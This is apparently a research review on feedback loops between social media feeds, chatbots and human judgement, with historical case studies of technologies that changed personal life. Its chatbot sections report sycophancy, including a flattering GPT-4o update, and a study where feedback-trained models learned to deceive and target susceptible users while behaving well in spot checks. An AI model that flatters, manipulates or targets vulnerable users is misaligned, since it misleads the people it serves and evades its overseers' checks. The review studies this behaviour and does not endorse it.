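The longest of these trials, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), changed feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension gave 9,386 Americans either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and moral outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts likely to interest both parties and the other with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties. The fifth added news from credible sources.

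Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees. Adding news and ranking outrage lower reduced polarization the most, by 0.044 and 0.042 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues found no change in empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news.

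The experiment had ten main outcomes. Even if nothing had worked, ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. All five rankings reduced polarization, which is somewhat reassuring, but they shared one control group, so a chance difference in that group would have affected all five comparisons. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly when the extension added news or challenged stereotypes.

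A second experiment from the same election studied what people believe about one another. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, 2,000 American partisans used the social network Bluesky for eight weeks with one of three feeds: one ranked by engagement, one in chronological order, and one that gave less weight to politically extreme users. The researchers argue that engagement ranking makes people overestimate how hostile everyone else is. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), ranking by engagement amplified toxic and moralised political posts, and the redesigned feed reduced this without making the platform less enjoyable. If people do misjudge their opponents in this way, a feed could influence how they behave in public even if it did not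 change their own opinions.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from conflating different outcomes. All of these experiments changed what people saw, and several changed how long they stayed or what they clicked on. Changes in attitudes were smaller and less consistent, and nobody measured whether people had come to want different content. The closest evidence of a preference shift is which accounts people followed on X, because following is deliberate and has lasting effects, though people also follow accounts out of curiosity.

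Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, set up automated accounts, fed them Democratic or Republican videos and collected more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks. The two kinds of account received systematically different amounts of partisan content. Because the accounts were automated, the study shows what TikTok promotes but not whether it changes people's opinions.

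The experiments also made different changes to the feed. A chronological feed removes the ranking but keeps hostile posts from accounts the user already follows, while the extension used by Piccardi and colleagues moved nearly all hostile posts out of view. This could be why moving hostile posts on X affected polarization and switching the whole algorithm on or off did not. Some attitudes may also be easier to change than others, since opinions about a current investigation or war are probably less settled than party loyalty.

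Timing is another possible reason. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch from X's algorithmic feed to the chronological one, month by month. In about a third of the months, the chronological feed increased engagement instead of reducing it. The simulation estimated whom people followed from their retweets, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it suggests that a result from one summer may not hold at other times.

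All of the experiments on real platforms treated scattered individuals, whose friends and favourite creators carried on as before, as they would if those individuals were in a holdout group. Stray and colleagues expect a change across a whole platform to have a larger effect, because less polarised users share less polarising posts and creators would adapt to the new ranking. This is reasonable, but their experiment couldn't test it. If each one-degree change in everyone else moved a person a further 0.3 degrees, an effect of 1.5 degrees would grow to about 2.1. No one has measured this further effect, and it could be close to zero.

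A better test would change the feeds in some whole communities and leave them unchanged in others. Facebook's spread through American colleges one at a time comes closer to this because it reached entire networks at once. But it lets researchers compare colleges with and without the site, rather than two ways of ranking posts.

### Effects too slow for a trial

Proponents of the feedback loop can argue that opinions take years to form, so a trial of a few weeks will miss most of the change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their sessions could not rule out effects from months or years of exposure, or effects on a small group of vulnerable viewers.

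The reply is right that a short trial can produce a null result even when the long-term effect is large. Suppose a feed eventually moves opinions by 0.3 standard deviations, with half of that shift occurring in the first year. After three months, opinions would have moved by only 0.05 standard deviations, well within the range that Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out. The results from X also fit the earlier warning that a holdout group of long-time users may start too late to show how recommendations have already changed them.

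But people can also use this reply to dismiss any evidence against the claim. In the news model, with the weights used earlier, each article moves the reader 30% of the remaining distance to her final opinion, so her drift would be obvious within a day. If the weights on her original view and on each article were both a hundred times smaller, she would reach the same final opinion but need more than a hundred times as many articles. A believer can therefore explain a null result after three months by assuming smaller weights, and do so again after six months or six years.

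To avoid this, people who believe in the effect have to predict its size and how fast it grows. If it takes a year to reach half its full size, it should be about 1.8 times as large after six months as after three. Researchers could check this by surveying the same people repeatedly, and a flat effect would be evidence against that growth rate.

The existing trials are weak evidence for this. Six months of reranking on three platforms produced an effect no larger than one week of reranking on X. But the two studies used different rankings and different versions of the thermometer measure, and Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. They suspect that their trial was long enough to capture the full effect, because users tend to adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. That estimate comes from industry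 experience of how people use platforms, and political feelings may not settle as quickly.

The strongest evidence against the claim that ranking slowly changes people would come from an experiment on new users, who have no history with the platform. A company could give a random group of them chronological feeds for several years. If their attitudes and the accounts they followed ended up the same as those of the other new users, within a narrow margin of error, the claim would be hard to defend.

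Even a clear difference would show only that recommendations matter. To test the feedback loop itself, the company would have to compare two initially identical recommenders, one that keeps learning from its users and one that stops. If people with the first drifted no further than people with the second, the loop would be adding nothing to the drift. None of these experiments made that comparison, and outside researchers would struggle to do it alone. Liu and colleagues had trouble recruiting enough people even for half-hour sessions.

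## Feedback between chatbots and human judgement

A feed chooses among things that other people have made, but a chatbot writes its answer after reading what the user has just told it. Suppose the woman with the recipe asks a chatbot whether she is right to stop speaking to her sister. Her account leaves out her sister's side of the quarrel, and the chatbot has no other information about it, so her bias enters the loop through her question, before any retraining. If she likes the answer, she may press the thumbs-up button, and the company may use that rating to train its next model. A chatbot can therefore be part of a quick loop within the conversation and a slow one through training.

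### Learning a bias from a machine

The clearest laboratory demonstration of bias passing from people to AI and back did not use a chatbot. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main one, people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder. The experiment had three stages:

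1. Fifty people judged 100 groups of faces each. They called 53.08% of them "more sad", a small bias that shrank with practice.
2. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements. When they tested it on 300 new groups, it classified 65.33% as "more sad".
3. Fifty new people judged groups of faces, saw the network's answer after each one and could then change their own. They had called 49.9% of the groups "more sad" when working alone. With the network they averaged 56.3%, rising from 50.72% in the first of six blocks to 61.44% in the last.

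The figures in the third stage include only people's first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's judgements of the same faces. People had therefore learned the bias and were not just copying the network.

The network enlarged the bias because it learned from noisy human judgements, which were right only 63% of the time. When the researchers trained it on correct answers instead, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it called every group "more sad". This is the best strategy when the faces don't help predict the labels, because always answering "more sad" matches 53% of them, while giving that answer 53% of the time matches only 50.2%. Haupt's recommender gave everyone the majority's content for the same reason.

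Glickman and Sharot also replaced the network with people. These participants saw 100 of the first group's judgements and then called 54.8% of new sets of faces "more sad", which was not significantly more than the first group did. In two further versions, the researchers misled participants about whether their partner was a person or an AI.

| Source of the partner's answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer when the partner disagreed | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
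|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The label strongly affected whether people deferred immediately. The bias they learned over time depended on both the label and the answers, because the network's answers leaned further towards sadness.

The third group's average bias of 6.4 points was about twice the 3.08 points that the network had learned from. This is a multiplier above one in the microphone and loudspeaker analogy. But Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the new answers, so they did not show that the bias would keep growing. They also don't know how long the bias lasts once people stop working with the AI.

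The same process can improve judgement. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. They worked with one algorithm that was always correct, one that overestimated by about 25 points and one that made random errors. With the correct algorithm, people's own average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. With the biased one, their estimates rose by about two points. On a common scale, the two effects were equally large, but participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, which gave them less reason to guard against the biased one.

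A final experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. After looking at these images, participants picked a white man as the probable financial manager in 38.2% of choices, up from 32.4% before. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase. Since the control group saw no people, an equally lopsided set of real photographs might have had the same effect.

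### How approval trains agreement

The face network pushed everyone in the same direction, but a chatbot can push each person towards the view they already hold. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user instead of giving accurate answers or good advice. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), early work by Perez and colleagues found that larger language models were more likely to repeat the answer a user preferred. *When the market asks no price* reports that in ELEPHANT, a later benchmark that described the same conflict from each side in turn, models sided with whoever was asking in 48% of cases. If the woman's sister also asked for advice, both might hear that they were right.

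Sycophancy comes partly from training, which can amplify raters' slight preference for agreement. Companies collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the chatbot to get high predicted ratings. Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to agree with a user or correct her, and raters prefer the agreeable answer 55% of the time. A common form of this training multiplies the odds of agreement by (55/45)*ⁿ*, where *n* measures how strongly the training favours high predicted ratings. If *n* is 10, the odds rise from even to about 7.4 to 1, and the chatbot agrees 88% of the time.

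In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

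The usual tests before release had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and relied on the positive results. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

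Because several things changed at once, we can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings. But the case shows that users' approval can rise while advice gets worse, much as clicks and viewing time can be misleading measures of a feed's quality. It is also an example of negative feedback, since the company noticed the problem within days, partly from what users told it. The problem would be harder to notice if a model became slightly more agreeable with every update.

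Training on approval can also produce a chatbot that treats some users worse than others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

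Spot checks could easily miss this, because a random sample of 50 users would have about a 36% chance of including no susceptible users. Average ratings would also look healthy. But the users were simulated, so the study shows what this kind of training can produce, not how often it happens in chatbots that people use.

### Confidence and close relationships

In the last step of the loop, agreement makes people more confident. Suppose the woman is 70% sure she is right about her sister, and believes the chatbot is an independent adviser who is right 70% of the time. If it agrees with her, she should become about 84% sure. But if it would have agreed no matter what she said, its agreement is not evidence, and she should still be 70% sure.

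Experiments on this step have produced mixed results. A 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* found that sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and more trusting of the AI, according to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*. Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic conversations about politics made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. However, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) points out that Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with one designed to be the opposite, so some of the difference could have come from the second AI challenging people. It also notes that Rathje and colleagues found no effect from standard models, only from some models instructed to agree or disagree.

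*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) avoided the first problem by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with one that took no side. The researchers, from Oxford, Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations.

The first study found that people mainly want emotional support and reassurance from friends and family, not from AI. In the second, participants discussed a personal problem with a chatbot. Those who had the sycophantic version felt they had received more of both, but did not rate its information as any better. In the third, people who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected it to take slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand the same problem. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked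 about it enough.

The fourth study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Some had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a control group had none. The conversations were about situations in which the user might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

| Outcome | Sycophantic chatbot compared with neutral |
|---|---|
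| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot for advice | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 |
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | 5.51 instead of 5.70 out of 7 |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference |
| Intellectual humility | No detectable difference |
| Certainty about one's own view | No detectable difference |

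The last row counts against the idea that agreement steadily builds confidence, at least on personal matters over three weeks. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues also found that one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not increase how much people blamed the other person in a conflict. The clearest change was that users of the sycophantic version felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in social satisfaction.

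These effects are small, and the satisfaction measure was exploratory. The study used an older version of GPT-4o that was instructed to be sycophantic, so the results may not apply to a current chatbot with its normal settings. Still, if people take more of their problems to a chatbot and fewer to friends, they lose some of the disagreement that could have corrected them.

### How much agreement people want

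In the fifth study, 500 people talked to all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

People seem to like agreement from chatbots only up to a point, which may limit how far competition between companies increases sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people thought an already agreeable chatbot was less useful and enjoyable when it was made more agreeable, and slightly fewer wanted to use it again. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 398 participants discuss policy or get feedback on an email, using a chatbot that was either ordinary, instructed to put accuracy first, or mildly or strongly sycophantic. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful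 and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate either sycophantic version higher than the ordinary one.

These results are consistent if most people like roughly as much agreement as chatbots already provide. Approval would then make a blunt chatbot more agreeable, but only up to that level. The preference may also depend on the subject, since Ibrahim and colleagues asked about personal problems and Conlon and Schwardmann about economic decisions.

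### Sycophancy in late 2026

Language models have become much better at standing by a correct answer when a user challenges them. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated tests behind 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception had largely disappeared, including the finding that models abandon correct answers when challenged. But models now adjust their praise to the user's preferences, another form of sycophancy, even more than the original study found. For example, they rate a piece of writing more highly when the user says they like it.

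*SPINE* (2026) pressured models over many turns and found that all of them gave in more often as the conversation went on. Among the commercial models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 resisted best. Models also resisted unethical requests better than false assumptions built into a question.

Other recent results are less encouraging. The ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini, the small model that Naveed and Fain used, agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test. Its accuracy was 59.6% when a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, and 81.9% when the researchers told it to put accuracy first. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports that, in a study by UNESCO and University College London, researchers could quickly persuade popular models to abandon established scientific facts about the climate.

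How sycophantic models appear depends heavily on the type of test, but sycophancy does not seem to be rising overall. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend over time.

Memory could change this by carrying a user's views from one conversation into the next. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Giving a model a profile of the user tended to increase agreement the most, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now an old model. Models reflected a person's viewpoint more only when they could accurately infer it. Ibrahim and colleagues erased the chat history after each session, so their three-week trial did not include the effect of memory.

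### Delusions

Some people have developed delusions during long exchanges with chatbots. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, by the European think tank CFG, describes a 2026 case report of a woman with no psychiatric history who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot had repeatedly validated the idea. A case report can't show whether she would have become ill anyway, and CFG accepts that causes are hard to establish.

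Dohnány and colleagues call one of several proposed mechanisms a "technological *folie à deux*", after the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. The user offers an unusual idea, the chatbot supports it, and the user returns with a stronger version. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of the subject, suggests that feeling understood may itself make people less critical, whatever the chatbot agrees with. It also warns that researchers use "sycophancy" to mean different things, including validating a belief, elaborating on it and mirroring the user's emotions.

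The review cites an analysis of chat logs by Moore and colleagues, who found that conversations tended to continue longer when a chatbot endorsed a delusion or told the user they had grand significance. This fits the proposed loop, but the cause could run the other way, since someone experiencing a delusion may write more and give the chatbot more to endorse.

None of this evidence shows how often chatbots cause delusions. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many users develop delusions and how many similar people do so without a chatbot. By 2026, ChatGPT had a billion weekly users. If one in 10,000 of them developed a first delusion each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, there would be 100,000 such cases a year. The number of reported cases is therefore weak evidence of the average risk.

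### Conversations that correct people

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether ordinary sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour. About 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much to give a stranger or what a stock would be worth. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes.

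The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who started with opposite leanings ended up closer together after talking to it. The gap between their choices was about 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot, and the conversations reduced it by 0.22. With a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. Of 249 experts who predicted the effect of the ordinary chatbot, 82% expected the gap to widen.

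Narrower gaps aren't necessarily an improvement, since two people may have good reasons to give different amounts to a stranger. But in tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learn from a biased adviser by correcting for its bias. Suppose a user guesses 110, the right answer is 100, and the chatbot says 105. If she knows that it usually goes halfway towards the user's guess, she can work out that the answer is 100. If a new version says 108 and she reasons as before, she will arrive at 106. Sycophancy would then do the most damage when it increases without people realising. Consistent with this explanation, gaps narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less.

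Chatbots can also change much firmer beliefs. In a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue against it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. An ordinary chatbot, without such instructions, may not try to correct people. Someone could also use the same persuasive ability to spread a false belief.

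### Which way the loop runs

A simple model shows how the same kind of conversation can correct one person and mislead another. Let *x* be the distance between a user's belief and the truth. The chatbot repeats a share *s* of her error and adds an error of its own, *b*, so its answer is *sx* + *b* away from the truth. She then moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the answer:

new *x* = (1 − *a*(1 − *s*)) · *x* + *ab*

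The table assumes that she starts 10 units from the truth and moves 30% of the way each time.

| Share of her error repeated (*s*) | Chatbot's own error (*b*) | After one conversation | After ten | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 10.6 | 17.9 | Keeps growing |

A moderately sycophantic chatbot still corrects a user's mistaken belief, but more slowly. If the chatbot also has a bias *b* and repeats a fraction *s* of her error, her error settles at *b*/(1 − *s*), so repeating half of her error doubles the lasting effect of the bias. A chatbot that fully agrees with her leaves her belief unchanged, though she may become more certain of it. Her error grows without limit only if the chatbot goes further than she does, so it matters whether a chatbot only validates a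 delusion or elaborates on it.

The experiments roughly fit this pattern. The accurate algorithm in the dots task resembles the first row. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot behaved as if *s* were below one, and their more sycophantic version as if it were close to one. The model leaves out people's ability to correct for a chatbot's bias. It also treats *a* as fixed, although Glickman and Sharot found that people deferred to their partner far more often when they thought it was an AI.

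The value of *a* also depends on whether people think for themselves before they ask. Cognitive offloading means relying on a tool for memory, attention or reasoning. It becomes belief offloading when people let an AI settle what they believe, and *a* is then close to one. That is harmless if the answer is right, but if it is wrong, users don't apply their own judgement to catch the error.

The evidence here mostly concerns skills, not beliefs. CFG cites research on developers learning a new programming language, in which those who had AI write or fix their code understood the language less well than those who asked it for explanations. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* surveyed students and found that those who saw their AI tutor as more sycophantic regulated their own learning less and depended on AI more, though the survey can't show which came first,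 the perceived sycophancy or these habits.

Offloading could also affect the slow loop through training, much as showing people predicted ratings distorts the film ratings a recommender learns from. The face experiment recorded people's judgements before they saw the network's answer, but a company often sees only the decisions people make after consulting its AI. A new model trained on those decisions would learn some of the old model's mistakes.

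## Technologies that changed personal life without anyone intending it

Axes and cars don't learn from their users, so historical examples can't show the feedback loops that recommendation feeds and chatbots can create. An example can still show that technology changes personal life unintentionally, but only if private life changed, the technology caused the change, and nobody intended it. Several famous examples fail at least one of these conditions.

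### Steel axes in Australia

The Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people of Cape York in northern Australia, used stone axes to get food, build shelters and keep warm. In the first half of the twentieth century they replaced these with steel axes from Christian missions. In *Steel axes for stone-age Australians*, the anthropologist Sharp (1952) argued that this better tool was undermining their whole society.

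Métraux retells the case in *The Revolution of the Ax*. Only men made and owned stone axes. They got the stone from another region in exchange for spears, and much of this trade took place at initiation festivals. Women used the axes most, but had to borrow them from a husband, father or uncle, and young men had to ask their elders. The missionaries then gave steel axes to women and adolescents as well as men, either as pay or to win favour. The new owners no longer had to borrow axes, so the older men lost prestige. For the first time, speakers used the word "axe" with a feminine possessive. The festivals also became less lively, since nobody had to go there for stone.

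Sharp went further and predicted that Yir Yoront culture would collapse, with people abandoning their totemic beliefs entirely. Yir Yoront myths linked each clan to its totems, which were animals, objects or events belonging to its ancestral land. Two clans claimed the steel axe, and Sharp thought the myths could not absorb the axe and everything else Europeans were bringing.

In *Goods and Gods*, Taylor investigated whether they had. He began fieldwork in 1968 at Edward River, a settlement of about 280 people that included some Yir Yoront and members of neighbouring groups Sharp had also studied. Children and adults could still recite their main totems. To explain where white people came from, they had added a few lines to an old story about a burning hut, saying that white people were the first to jump out. People didn't need a local myth for every foreign object because they assumed that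 Europeans had their own "stories" for the things they made. Men still owned the axes, and women had to borrow them.

Taylor concluded that Sharp had mistaken a temporary disturbance over the supply of European goods for a fatal one. However, the last initiation ceremony at the settlement was in 1946, and Taylor also reported widespread alcohol abuse and violence, though he did not trace either to the axe.

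Sharp's narrower claim, that steel axes weakened older men's authority for a time, is plausible but hard to confirm. He had no similar group without steel axes for comparison, and the axes came from missions that also offered work, food and a new religion. Métraux's claim that the axe was the only new element in his main cases is hard to accept, because he also reports that the people had become dependent on missionaries. He concedes that the axe alone did not demoralise them.

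Steel axes had different effects elsewhere. When the ethnographer Allan Holmberg gave them to some of the Siriono of Bolivia, a person could cut out six or more palm hearts a day, compared with one using a wooden pole. People also collected far more honey, brewed more mead and quarrelled more when drunk, partly because only some of them had received axes. But the Tupari of Brazil told a visitor that they got on better since they had axes, because nobody went hungry. They had earned the axes by working as rubber gatherers, and brought home diseases that killed many people.

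### Appliances and housework

Washing machines and vacuum cleaners were meant to save labour. In *More Work for Mother*, the historian Cowan argued that they had not given American women more free time, and that women still spent as long on housework as they had in the early twentieth century. This contradicted the view Cowan had earlier described as standard among sociologists, that industry had taken over most of the family's work.

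One of Cowan's explanations is that machines often replaced the labour of men, children and servants. An iron stove, for example, burned less wood than an open hearth, which mainly spared the men and boys who chopped it. A family that bought a washing machine might stop paying a laundress, and the housewife would then do the washing herself.

The other explanation is that standards rose. If washing a load by hand takes four hours and a machine takes one, a family that washes one load a week saves three hours. But if everyone starts changing their clothes more often and the family washes four loads, it saves no time. The clothes are cleaner, though, so the machine still did some good even if the hours stayed the same. When the book came out in 1983, Kirkus Reviews similarly complained that it equated the open hearth with the microwave.

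Time-use studies support Cowan for part of the century. Joann Vanek's *Time Spent in Housework* (1974) found that American women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s. Valerie Ramey's *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009) included women with jobs and estimated that the average for women of working age fell by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965, and by another twelve by 2005. Men's time rose by 13 hours a week between 1900 and 2005.

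A Pew Research Center analysis also shows the later fall. Mothers did 32 hours of housework a week in 1965 and about 18 in 2011 (reported in Vanderkam, 2013, *Would women earn more if they did less at home?*). Some of that time seems to have gone to children. Mothers in two-income couples averaged more than 30 hours of paid work but still spent more time on childcare than mothers did in 1965, when the average was eight hours of paid work.

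Appliances did not free most housewives before the 1960s, but "more work for mother" is wrong about the period after that. It's also unclear how far the machines themselves raised standards, because advertisers, public health campaigns and the disappearance of servants all pushed in the same direction. *Appliances and Their Impact* (Bittman et al., 2004) compared Australian households with and without particular appliances and found that owning them rarely reduced women's housework. That fits Cowan's account, but families with more housework may also be more likely to buy machines.

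### Cars and courtship

People bought cars for transport, but critics soon blamed cars for changing how young Americans courted. Beth Bailey's history *From Front Porch to Back Seat* (1988) describes the older custom of "calling", in which a young man visited a woman at home, usually at her or her mother's invitation and with her family nearby. By the mid-1920s dating had largely replaced it. Dates took place away from home, which gave couples privacy from their parents. They also cost money, and because the man normally paid, he also did the inviting, so women lost some of their control over who courted them.

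Robert and Helen Lynd saw the change under way in Muncie, Indiana, the disguised subject of their 1929 book *Middletown*. In 1923 the city had roughly two cars for every three families. A judge told the Lynds that the car had become a "house of prostitution on wheels". Records gave the place of the offence for 30 girls who came before the juvenile court for "sex crimes" in one year, and for 19 of them it was a car.

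That figure shows where the police or parents caught people, but not how many would have gone somewhere else without a car. The Lynds had no comparable city without cars, and Muncie's young people were also going to more films and staying in school longer.

Bailey's account gives a better reason to doubt that cars caused dating. She traces dating to working-class city life, where many young women had no parlour for receiving callers. The word "date" was already in use in the 1890s, when hardly any Americans had a car. In her view, the car sped up a change that had already begun, especially outside the cities. Dance halls, cinemas and women's wages could have had much the same effect in cities.

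### Television and the size of families

Television reached different places at different times, which allows a much better test of its effects. In the 1970s and 1980s, the network Globo expanded across Brazil with its novelas, soap operas that much of the population watched. Brazilian women were having many children at the time, but most of the novelas' main female characters had one child or none.

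*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) used census data from 1970 to 1991 to compare births in areas that already received Globo's television signal with births in areas that did not yet. It estimated that the signal reduced a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by about 5% of its average level, roughly the same effect as 1.6 extra years of schooling. The effect was largest among poorer women and those in the middle or later part of their childbearing years, which suggests that women were stopping having children earlier rather than starting later.

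A 5% reduction is large for a soap opera, but Brazil's fertility rate fell by half, from about 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991. Even if every woman had received Globo's signal, a 5% reduction from 5.8 would be about 0.3 children per woman, only around a tenth of the fall.

The researchers give two reasons to think the novelas themselves reduced births, rather than television keeping people up in the evening or advertising things that cost money. First, the arrival of a rival network that mostly showed imported programmes had no similar effect. Second, parents named children after novela characters. A passage quoted in *Media Exposure and Reproductive Behavior* (2013) reports that, where people received Globo, there was about a 33% chance that the twenty most popular baby names would include a main character from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5% elsewhere. This shows that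 viewers took the characters as models, although choosing a name is a much smaller commitment than having fewer children.

Viewers' shift toward the smaller families they saw on screen may have been unintended. Some of Globo's writers did hope to influence Brazilian society, but Globo wasn't campaigning for family planning, unlike the Mexican producer Miguel Sabido, who made a novela in 1977 specifically to promote it. Small families are also convenient in dramas about love affairs, so Globo's writers may have chosen them more for the plot than because of any view about birth rates.

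### Cable television in India

Jensen and Oster (2007), in *The Power of TV*, studied the arrival of cable television in Indian villages. Popular programmes showed city families in which women had more education and freedom than most viewers. They interviewed the same women over three years and compared villages that gained cable with those whose access did not change. After cable arrived, women reported more autonomy, found wife-beating less acceptable and were less likely to prefer sons. More girls went to school, and fewer women had babies.

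Some of these effects appeared within a year or two and were as large as the difference associated with about five years of education. Births fell mainly because women waited longer between them, and a three-year study can't show whether they were postponing children or would have fewer in the end. Women may also have learned from television which answers about wife-beating sound modern without changing their views, although that would not explain the drop in births.

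Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2019), in *All you need is cable TV?*, reproduced most of the results using the original data and code, but found no effect on women without education. When they grouped the survey questions in a way they thought theory supported better, the effect on tolerance of violence shrank and the effect on autonomy weakened. They also found errors and questionable assumptions in how the original study had constructed its school enrolment data.

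Jensen and Oster disputed the 2014 report. The dispute is partly about judgement, since there is no single correct way to combine a dozen survey answers into an index. Both sides also have limited data, because only 21 of the 180 villages gained cable during the study, and neighbours who get cable together don't provide independent evidence. Splitting the women by education makes each estimate less certain, so finding no effect among uneducated women is weak evidence that there was none. It would also be surprising if cable had no effect on them, because in Brazil the poorest women responded most.

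The school results are the least secure. The attitudes and births probably did change, by an amount that this study can't pin down.

### Facebook before it had a feed

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other American colleges over the next two and a half years. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the dates it reached 775 colleges with a twice-yearly national survey of students' mental health from 2000 to 2008. They compared how students' answers changed at colleges that had just received Facebook with how they changed over the same period at colleges whose access stayed the same. If poor mental health rose by five points at colleges that had just received Facebook and by three at the others, the estimated effect of Facebook would be two points.

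Facebook's arrival at a college raised an index of poor mental health among students by 0.085 standard deviations (standard error 0.033). The researchers calculate that this is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, and is about 22% as large as the effect of losing a job on mental health. The estimate covers all students at a college, including the roughly 15% who never joined Facebook.

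Facebook probably made students feel worse by leading them to compare themselves with other students. The effect was larger for those who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook also changed what students believed about their classmates' drinking, which appeared in photographs and posts, but not what they believed about other drugs. There was little sign that students felt worse because the site disrupted their work or sleep.

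Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, calls this one of the better designs in a field of weak ones, but he isn't convinced. The method assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount at every group of colleges. Facebook went to elite universities first and community colleges last, and students at the elite universities already had worse mental health, by about as much as the estimated effect. Without the first group of colleges, the estimate falls to 0.059 (standard error 0.040) and is no longer statistically significant.

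The two figures are well within each other's margin of error, so the difference between them doesn't show that the original estimate is wrong. Braghieri and colleagues replied that the first colleges should show larger effects, because their students were more vulnerable and had Facebook for longer. Eckles worries that these same differences make the colleges a poor comparison.

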